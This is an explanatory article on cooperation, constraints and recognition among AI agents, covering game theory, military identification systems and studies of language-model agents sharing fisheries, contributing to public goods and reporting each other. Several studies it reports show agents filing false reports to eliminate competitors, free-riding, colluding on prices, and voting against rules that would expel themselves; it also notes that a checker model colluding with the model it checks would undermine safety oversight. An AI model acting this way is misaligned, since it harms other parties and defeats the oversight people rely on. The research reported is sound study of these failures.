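# Goals, constraints and friend-or-foe identification for AI agents in multi-agent systems

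## What goals, constraints and recognition do in a population of agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in one environment, so what each achieves depends partly on the others. An agent here is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal with some independence, such as one that negotiates with suppliers or repairs software while its user is asleep. There are now many such agents, and many of them are copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, which are running copies of the model, each with its own context and task. Two instances of the same model can work for opposite sides, for example when a buyer and a seller use the same product.

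An agent's objective is what someone has trained, rewarded or instructed it to achieve. A constraint restricts how the agent may pursue that objective, whether through training, a written rule or software that blocks certain actions. A recognition mechanism is any method an agent uses to decide whether to trust another agent. For example, an agent's objective might be to book cheap freight. Its owner constrains it with a spending limit, and it needs a recognition mechanism to tell a haulier's agent from an impostor's before it hands over a delivery address.

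Here, an agent is a friend if its expected conduct makes cooperating with it worthwhile, and a foe if that conduct makes cooperation harmful. The terms describe an agent's conduct in a particular interaction rather than its character, so the haulier's agent may be a friend in making the delivery and a foe in negotiating the price.

### Two games

How much recognition can do depends on the payoffs, and two standard games from game theory show the range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

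| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting whatever its partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The game is therefore a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

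In a single round, knowing its partner does not give an agent a reason to cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the agent scores 3*p* on average by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, by defecting. The advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, which grows as the partner becomes more likely to cooperate. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

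Reward design can change an agent's objective. An agent rewarded for the sum of both payoffs gets 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and only 5 from exploiting one. A constraint can penalize defection, and a penalty of more than 2 for each defection makes cooperation the better choice whether the partner cooperates or defects. Recognition becomes useful once the game repeats, because an agent can then cooperate with partners that have cooperated before and defect against the rest.

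The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner joins | Partner stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent stays out** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here an agent does best by joining if it expects its partner to join, and by staying out otherwise, so it is stable for everyone to join and also for everyone to stay out. The obstacle to joint action is doubt about whether the partner will join. If the partner joins with probability *p*, joining yields 4*p* on average and staying out yields a certain 2, so joining is better only when *p* is above 1/2.

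A friend in this game is an agent that will join, and a foe is one that won't. A foe need not be malicious. It may have the same objective as the others and have concluded, perhaps correctly, that no other agent will join.

### A badge in the stag hunt

Suppose 30% of the agents in a population are friends. A sensible agent that can't tell which ones will stay out, because joining yields only 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average.

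Now suppose agents can carry a badge. A badge is a tag, meaning an observable mark that carries no guarantee about its bearer's behaviour. In this population 95% of friends carry it, and so do 20% of foes. The probability that a badge-holder is a friend follows from Bayes' rule, which here just means dividing the friends with badges by everyone with a badge:

P(friend | badge) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

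That probability is above the threshold of 1/2, so the agent joins badge-holders and avoids everyone else. If 80% of foes copy the badge, the same calculation gives 0.285 / 0.845, or about 0.34, well below the threshold. In a population of 1,000, that is 285 friends among 845 badge-holders.

| | 20% of foes carry the badge | 80% of foes carry the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Friends with a badge | 285 | 285 |
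| Foes with a badge | 140 | 560 |
| Chance that a badge-holder is a friend | 67% | 34% |
| Average payoff from joining badge-holders only | 2.29 | 1.45 |
| Average payoff from always staying out | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent can make two kinds of mistake. False acceptance is treating a foe as a friend, and false rejection is treating a friend as a foe. When few foes copy the badge, an agent that relies on it would falsely accept 140 of the 1,000 agents and falsely reject 15. Once more than about 41% of foes copy it, relying on the badge is worse than ignoring it, so the agent goes back to staying out. It then accepts no foes but rejects all 300 friends, including the 285 who carry a genuine badge.

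A badge that works in one population may also be useless in another with more foes, even if foes copy it no more often. If only 10% of the population are friends, and the original badge is still on 95% of friends and 20% of foes, an agent with the badge has about a 35% chance of being a friend.

The threshold of 1/2 also comes from the payoffs. An agent that joins a foe loses 2, because it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by staying out, and an agent that refuses a friend also loses 2. In general, the agent should join when the probability of a friend exceeds the loss from a false acceptance divided by the sum of the losses from both errors. If the payoff for staying out were 3, the agent would lose 3 from a false acceptance and only 1 from a false rejection. The threshold would then rise to 3/4, and a badge that indicates a friend with 67% probability would no longer be enough.

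This example is artificial in two ways. It holds the friends' conduct fixed, whereas real agents would make the same calculation about everyone else, and one agent's doubt could increase the others'. The payoff table also gives a foe no reason to copy the badge, because a foe that stays out gets 2 whatever its partner does. A foe would have a reason if it gained something outside the table, such as goods that a trusting partner hands over in advance, or if the encounter were really a Prisoner's Dilemma, where it would get 5 from a trusting partner.

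### Military identification friend or foe

Armed forces faced the copying problem when they began using radar. Radar let operators detect aircraft and ships at night and through cloud, but it didn't show whose they were. In 1939 the US Navy mounted a set of rotating metal rods on a destroyer, which made the ship's radar echo pulse in a recognisable pattern. The rods were in effect a badge that an enemy could easily have copied. This episode comes from *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* also explains the system of challenges and coded replies that replaced such marks.

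In the encrypted mode of the Mark XII, the US system of the time, a device called an interrogator sends a radio query toward an unknown aircraft that a ship's radar has picked up. The query consists of four timing pulses and then up to 32 pulses of encrypted information, which a transponder on the aircraft checks to see whether the query is friendly. If it is, the transponder transmits three pulses after one of 16 possible delays, and the ship's operator sees the reply beside the radar contact. Otherwise the transponder stays silent, so that an enemy cannot trick the aircraft into revealing itself.

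A challenge has to be fresh, or an enemy can record a valid query or reply and retransmit it. Mark XII left time for this because operators changed its codes by a cumbersome process involving printed keys. A planned successor, the Mark XV, would have changed codes about once a second, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 1990 over its complexity and cost.

A correct reply is good evidence that a contact is a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Friends may be silent for many reasons, such as a broken transponder, the wrong code, or no transponder. Several pilots told analysts at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched their transponders off on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray query would give them away. As the office put it, a question-and-answer system therefore sorts contacts into friends and unknowns. Finding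 the foes among the unknowns takes other evidence, such as the characteristic radar echo of a particular engine.

The make-up of the population matters here, as it did with the badge. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 aircraft are friendly and that one friendly transponder in ten fails to respond. On average, 9.5 friends and 5 enemies then stay silent, so nearly two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly.

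On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier's escorts. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a Navy investigation which found that the sailors on watch did not know their ship's identification system was not working. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had just come on shift and that the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had left repeated faults in the system essentially unaddressed.

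The Navy's press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention the equipment and cites poor cohesion and too little joint training as the causes. Both explanations can be true. A broken interrogator can leave friends unidentified, but people still decide whether to treat an unidentified contact as an enemy, and the investigators found that the captain had enough other information to decide correctly.

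How to treat an unknown depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The study's general chapter, *Avoiding Fratricide*, compares two kinds of air defence. Fighters guarding an aircraft carrier assume in wartime that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship. Fighters defending a wide area behind several layers of defences assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence against it, because the next layer can engage an intruder they miss. Shooting down a friend is equally bad in both cases, but false acceptance (here, letting an enemy through) does far more harm at the carrier, so the default assumption differs. Rules strict enough to prevent nearly all friendly fire could also let the enemy inflict more casualties than the rules prevent.

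Military systems of this kind rely on secrets shared among friendly units, so an enemy who captures a working set and its keys may be able to produce the right replies. Digital signatures let others check a message without holding the secret key used to sign it. The signer's software condenses the message into a short number and combines it with the secret key to compute the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then run a test that fails if someone has altered the message or if a different key produced the signature. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the US federal standard, describes a further use of signatures as evidence to a third party, since the signer cannot easily disown one later. Someone can still copy an old message along with its signature, so a careful verifier sends a fresh challenge and asks for a signature on that. In the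 stag hunt, signed badges would make copying much harder, provided that the issuer gives keys only to friends and nobody steals one. But a signature establishes only that the signer holds a certain key, and a credential built on it (a checkable statement of who runs an agent and what it is authorised to do) cannot guarantee that the agent will join the hunt.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

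Even if recognition works perfectly, a population of agents can still fail. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure between agents that share an objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two versions of GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both had the objective of letting the ambulance through, and each followed a sound rule, but neither had a way to discover which rule the other was following. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure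 to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

They are less hopeful about conflict. They define it broadly, as agents with partly different objectives reaching an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fits the definition. Strictly, so does a stag hunt in which everyone stays out, because an agent that joins alone gets 0 while its partner keeps 2, and their interests thus differ slightly. As evidence, they cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Those models are old now and their successors may well do better, but greater ability does not remove a conflict between objectives. Two agents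 that faithfully serve people who want incompatible things will still have conflicting objectives.

Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want, often because it comes at the expense of a third party. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other station. The stations do best jointly when both cooperate and get 3 each, but the payoff table leaves out the drivers, who pay the higher price. Something close to this seems to have happened in Germany after petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report a study that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. This evidence comes from prices, and the stations did not need to agree on them, because software that adjusts to a rival's prices can learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

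A researcher who scored those algorithms on how often they cooperated would have rated them highly. That score is incomplete because it counts only the agents' dealings with one another. It is most misleading where people have deliberately set agents against each other, as with competing sellers or a safety scheme in which one model checks another's work. Such a scheme depends on the checker not siding with the model it checks. Better recognition can make matters worse in these settings, because a reliable badge helps cartel members find each other just as well as it helps honest hunters. Judging whether cooperation has succeeded requires counting the payoffs of everyone it affects, including people who were never players in the game.

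## Learning agents with selfish and social rewards

One way to make agents cooperate is to reward them for others' payoffs as well as their own. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's. The agent is selfish if *a* is 0 and gives both payoffs equal weight if *a* is 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, the agent's rewards for the four outcomes are as follows.

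| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If the partner cooperates, the agent does better by cooperating when 3 + 3*a* > 5, that is, when *a* > 2/3. If the partner defects, it does better by cooperating when 5*a* > 1 + *a*, that is, when *a* > 1/4. An agent with *a* above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does.

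When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner's action. Two agents with *a* = 1/2 can get stuck in an outcome where one cooperates and receives 0 while the other defects and receives 5. The cooperator won't switch, because it values this outcome at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1.5. A moderate concern for others can therefore leave one agent exploiting another that has the same objective.

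In the stag hunt, an agent that cares about its partner is more willing to risk hunting the stag. It joins the hunt if the probability that its partner will join exceeds 1/(2 + 2*a*), which is 1/2 for a selfish agent and 1/4 for an agent with *a* = 1. Two agents that care fully about each other can still both stay out if each thinks the probability that the other will join is less than 1/4.

An agent with a negative *a* values its partner's losses for their own sake. This doesn't change its choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish agent defects anyway, but it matters when harming another agent means giving up some reward. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another's by 50. A selfish agent has no reason to do this unless it expects the other to change its behaviour as a result, but an agent with *a* below −1/50 will do it regardless.

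### Fights over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies what selfish agents learn to do when they share resources. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive numerical rewards and adjust their behaviour to earn more. In the game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they pick. Each apple grows back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam at each other. An agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time, but its rival earns no reward for the hits.

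After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or if hits removed a rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. Agents benefited from removing a rival because they then had the apples to themselves for a while. Their *a* was 0 throughout, so they got no reward for the harm itself. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

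Larger neural networks learned to be more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking fruit. In a second game, Wolfpack, larger networks cooperated more. Two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it, and coordinating the hunt is the harder skill. These results don't support a general rule that more capable learners cooperate more, or that they cooperate less.

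Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, then changed the objective itself. They borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which agent *i* values an outcome at

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σ max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The α term penalizes having less than others and the β term penalizes having more, as crude models of envy and guilt respectively. In effect, the agent has a negative *a* toward agents that are ahead of it and a positive *a* toward agents that are behind. Because rewards arrive at different times, the researchers compared running totals that give older rewards gradually less weight.

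Groups of five agents played two games. In Harvest, an apple is more likely to regrow if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step rises from 0.5% with one neighbour to 5% with three or more, and a patch never recovers once the agents have picked it bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no direct reward. In both games, an agent can also fine another agent, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50, as in the example of costly harm above.

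Selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two agents in a group of five guilty agents began cleaning regularly and the group's total reward rose. Envy didn't help there, because fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt. One envious agent among five was enough, because it fined the others for taking too much. With α = 5, the best-performing value, an agent that trails one other by four apples receives a penalty of 5, so it gains by giving up 1 to impose a fine that closes the gap. However, the fines used up a large part of what the group had gained.

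The benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. This suggests that the new objective helped by immediately penalising behaviour whose harm came much later. Reinforcement learners have difficulty linking such delayed harm to its cause.

Hughes and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on the simpler approach of rewarding every agent for the group's total. Each agent gets credit for other agents' work, so it can't easily tell which of its own actions helped, and this gets harder as the group grows. It may also have no access to the others' rewards. An agent that learns this way adapts to its particular partners, so its behaviour may not carry over to new ones.

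### Altruists in mixed populations

Guilt led to cooperation in Cleanup only when every agent in the group had it. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose agents in a large population meet at random, and a share *q* of them are altruists, which always cooperate, while the rest are selfish and always defect. As in the earlier single-round calculation, an altruist earns 3*q* on average and a selfish agent earns 1 + 4*q*. If 90% are altruists, they earn 2.7 each, while the selfish agents earn 4.6.

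At *a* = 1, an altruist's objective assigns 5 to being the only cooperator and 2 to mutual defection, so it keeps cooperating with an agent that always defects. The altruist's owner earns nothing from these encounters. If owners replace their agents with whichever kind earns more, the altruists disappear, and the selfish agents that remain earn 1 each.

An agent can avoid this by making its concern depend on how others behave, as the envious agents roughly did. But then it has to tell cooperators from defectors, and it may have to give up some of its own reward to punish defectors.

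### Language models at a fishery

A language model playing such a game has already learned a good deal about fairness and fishing from text, and it can talk to the other players. The GovSim fishery, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is an early test of whether this helps. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

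Five agents can each take 10 tons a month from the lake forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month the agents take all that is left.

GovSim's best result, mentioned earlier, came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 47% of runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the other models never succeeded. The instructions did not encourage agents to be greedy or generous, and much of the failure seems to have come from poor foresight. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Removing the discussion increased overuse by about a fifth, again without any change to the agents' objectives.

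A single agent's *a* could also make a large difference. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total catch per agent fell by almost half. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

In the standard version, all five agents are instances of one model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). This makes it a favourable test, since copies are likely to reason alike.

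Newer models still have trouble with the fishery. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. With plenty of fish, groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When the agents could also write binding rules as short programs and vote on them, this rose to 75%. The gain is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. (Other versions of the fishery let agents report rule-breakers.)

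Rehm also shrank the lake until it could yield only 28 units a round, when five agents needed 35. The success rate was zero without rules and 2.5%, or one run in 40, with them. Kinder agents could not have fed all five, though they could have shared out the shortage differently. In practice, the agents rarely managed to do this. Across all the lakes, agents often proposed expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named the victim.

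In seven of the eight models, agents were also less likely to vote for their own proposed rule if it turned out to expel them. Qwen 3.5 122B agents approved their own rule 85% of the time when it expelled another agent and 3% of the time when it expelled them. Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start raised the success rate to 27.5%, and nearly all of those groups kept all five members.

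### Reasoning and selfish instructions

Better foresight may help an agent see that a lake will run out, but it may also help the agent see that free-riding pays. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public-goods game, in which seven instances of one model play 15 rounds. In each round an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent that contributes c<sub>i</sub> tokens in a group of N gets

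(20 − c<sub>i</sub>) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

When all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back about 0.23 of each token it puts in the pot. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing, although everyone gains if all contribute. By the same calculation as for the Prisoner's Dilemma, contributing is worthwhile in itself only if the agent gives every other member's payoff a weight above 9/16. Agents can also choose each round to join a group whose members may spend tokens to reward or punish one another, which can make contributing worthwhile for selfish agents too.

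| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Agents contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The bottom five are reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer. The prompt gave no goal, but o1-mini's stated reason for contributing nothing was that this maximized its own payoff.

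It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the difference, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and something else in their training may explain it. Average contributions from o3-mini also rose with the amount of reasoning, although the results for its highest setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

More recent evidence weakens the link further. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each to maximize its own points. In single-round games, the five newer models almost always defected, including two that don't use extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, and some of that cooperation came from confusion. It sometimes worked out correctly which action was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

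Defecting followed the instructions, since it earns the most points in a single round. The result shows that current models can carry out a selfish objective, but not what they do without one.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*. An agent that contributes its fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so contributing is better for the group only when *p* is above 1/2.

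Most of the models paid about 20 whatever the risk. Four of the five paid even when there was no risk, which cost them money and helped nobody. The researchers then told the agents that only their own final cash mattered. Without risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. But at a 10% risk both still paid about 20, which only a very cautious agent would have reason to do. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

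These models seem to contribute an equal share by default, and a stated objective only partly changes this. The default can look like concern for others when it happens to benefit the group, so a high rate of cooperation in one game is weak evidence of how an agent will act in another.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that does well alongside its own copies may do badly with strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested for this. Twenty-five teams built agents around the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. The organizers placed the agents in unfamiliar versions of five social situations, such as merchants haggling over fruit or workers deciding whether to strike, sometimes with uncooperative partners. Copies of an agent made up most of the group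 in "resident" tests, while in "visitor" tests the agent joined a group that mostly followed a different strategy.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from a simple baseline agent in their skill at persuasion. The model is far behind current ones, so this pattern matters more than the scores themselves. An agent may want a deal that benefits everyone but be unable to persuade a stubborn partner to accept it.

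Huynh and colleagues found that a group of current models can also fail because of a single partner. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target because each agent paid exactly 2 a round. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group just short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents could still reach the target with the same partner because they paid more than they needed to, but this generosity encourages free-riding. Next to five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only about half its fair share.

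The researchers then simulated agents copying whichever model earns more. In a population of six, all playing in the same group, this process favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, the resulting populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone had picked a model at random.

In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini prevailed at moderate and high risk. A free-rider still earns more than the others in its own group, but if it makes that group fail, it can earn less than fair-sharers in other groups. Whether altruists die out, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore depends on how much a defector harms itself and on whom it competes with.

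### Selfish agents under different rules

Tewolde and colleagues also kept the selfish objective but changed the rules of the game. In one version, agents could propose and vote on contracts that set payments based on their actions. For example, two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree that an agent who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, so a selfish agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does.

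With contracts, the models achieved on average 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% in the original games. They achieved 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator with published rules, and 59% when they repeated the game with the same partner. When partners changed and the models were shown each new partner's record, they achieved only 23% to 32%. In simulations where models that earned more became more common, cooperation became almost complete under contracts, mediation and repetition.

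Agents can cooperate without caring about each other if someone can enforce a contract between them or if they expect to meet again. But even when a contract is enforceable, everyone refusing to sign it can remain a stable outcome.

Owners also have reasons to avoid agents with a high *a*. An agent that negotiates a purchase and gives the seller's profit the same weight as its owner's savings has no reason to haggle. Its owner would probably prefer a more selfish agent, and the seller would probably want one for its own side too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that competent agents acting rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for everyone.

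The outcome also depends on whose payoffs each agent's objective includes. If the two petrol stations' pricing agents each gave the other station's profit a weight above 2/3, both would keep prices high without any contract or threat, unless they also gave weight to the drivers' payoffs.

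## Agents that can report one another for breaking rules

A contract or written rule is only useful if someone notices when an agent breaks it. The operator of a large platform can't watch every agent, but agents see much of what other agents do, so the operator could ask them to report violations. However, an agent might report a competitor that did nothing wrong, because it may earn more once the competitor is gone.

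*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests how language-model agents use the power to report each other and how a platform might limit abuse of that power. In the paper's simulations, an agent that the platform removes earns nothing for the rest of the run.

### Three simulated competitions

In the marketing simulation, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Every round, each agent writes a post, and 64 simulated users (a small language model playing different people) vote for their favourite. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the chatbot simulation, random pairs of agents answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner gets a reward of 1.

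The third simulation adapts GovSim's fishery. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each agent can take up to 100 a round. The fishery collapses if fewer than 100 fish remain. All three simulations last 15 rounds.

Every agent's prompt includes a short list of norms, which are written constraints on its behaviour. The marketing norms come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid deceptive claims and ads that shame people about their bodies. The chatbot norms come from OpenAI's policies and forbid helping with crimes, but also call for useful and accurate answers. The fishery norms come from a United Nations code and call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches. To report a violation, an agent names the offender and gives a reason.

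Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents in each population good, meaning set up to comply with the norms, and half bad. They made some of the bad agents by further training (finetuning) a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples had nothing to do with advertising, chatbot contests or fish, but earlier research had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

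The other bad agents got their aims from a prompt. The mildest version told them to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and a third explicitly told them to file reports for that purpose. Their good counterparts got a friendly prompt.

### What an agent gains by removing a rival

The simplest mechanism, Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. When the bad agents were finetuned, Naive removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in marketing and in the chatbot contest, because the bad agents filed many false reports. In the fishery, finetuned bad agents reported mostly real violations, and Naive worked much better.

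Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what an agent gains when a rival is removed. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, they average 4 each. Removing any one of them raises the average for the remaining 15 to about 4.27, whether or not the removed agent was honest.

A selfish agent in the fishery has a good reason to report overfishing accurately, because removing an overfisher saves far more fish than removing a careful rival. The lake regrows by at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents can take about 11 each indefinitely. Removing an agent that takes 100 saves nearly half of that regrowth, whereas removing a careful one saves only 11 fish.

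Some of the bad agents stated the motive explicitly. One marketing agent wrote that it would report another because the other's product seemed to be "a direct competitor to mine". Bad agents reasoned like this far more often than good ones, although nothing in their finetuning data concerned reports. With a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, agents also made false reports in marketing and chatbots and mostly accurate ones in the fishery.

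Still, the agents don't seem to have calculated their gains very closely. Removing one rival raises the average by 0.27 votes in a marketing population of 16 but by only about 0.02 in a population of 64, yet the rate of false reports was roughly the same in both. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that agents may abuse reports whenever they can, or that these models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust.

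Prompting agents to win at all costs increased false reports only modestly in marketing and chatbots. False reports came near the finetuned agents' level only when the agents were given a hint about abusing the system. In the fishery, the same instruction to win produced far more false reports than finetuning did, and the agents eliminated most of one another within three rounds, before overfishing had time to matter.

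### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive with four other mechanisms. In the first, Checked, a very small language model acts as verifier. It reads the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the platform removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. But an agent that lies faces no penalty when the verifier rejects its report, and it can try again in the next round.

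Backfire removes the reporter if the verifier rejects its report. This strongly deters lying, but it is just as harsh on an honest agent if the agent makes one mistake or the verifier wrongly disbelieves it.

RepVote gives each agent a reliability score for its record as a reporter:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and *f* is the number it has rejected. A newcomer starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two true reports and one false one. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the verifier checks the case only when the total reaches 2/3. One newcomer's report is enough, but an agent with a worse record has to report the same rival repeatedly or needs other agents to report that rival too. After each check, the total returns to zero and the reporters' scores change.

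RepVote has a loophole, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. An agent that files two true reports for every false one can stay at 2/3 forever. Their last mechanism, EscRepVote, makes each false report cost more than the one before:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6, and the third adds 9. The table shows the scores of an agent that has filed only false reports, and how many true reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

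| False reports | RepVote score | EscRepVote score | True reports to recover, RepVote | True reports to recover, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Suppose the verifier has rejected an agent's first three reports. Under RepVote, two reports from agents with this record are enough to trigger another check. Under EscRepVote, it takes seven, so the agent's accusations have little effect unless other agents agree.

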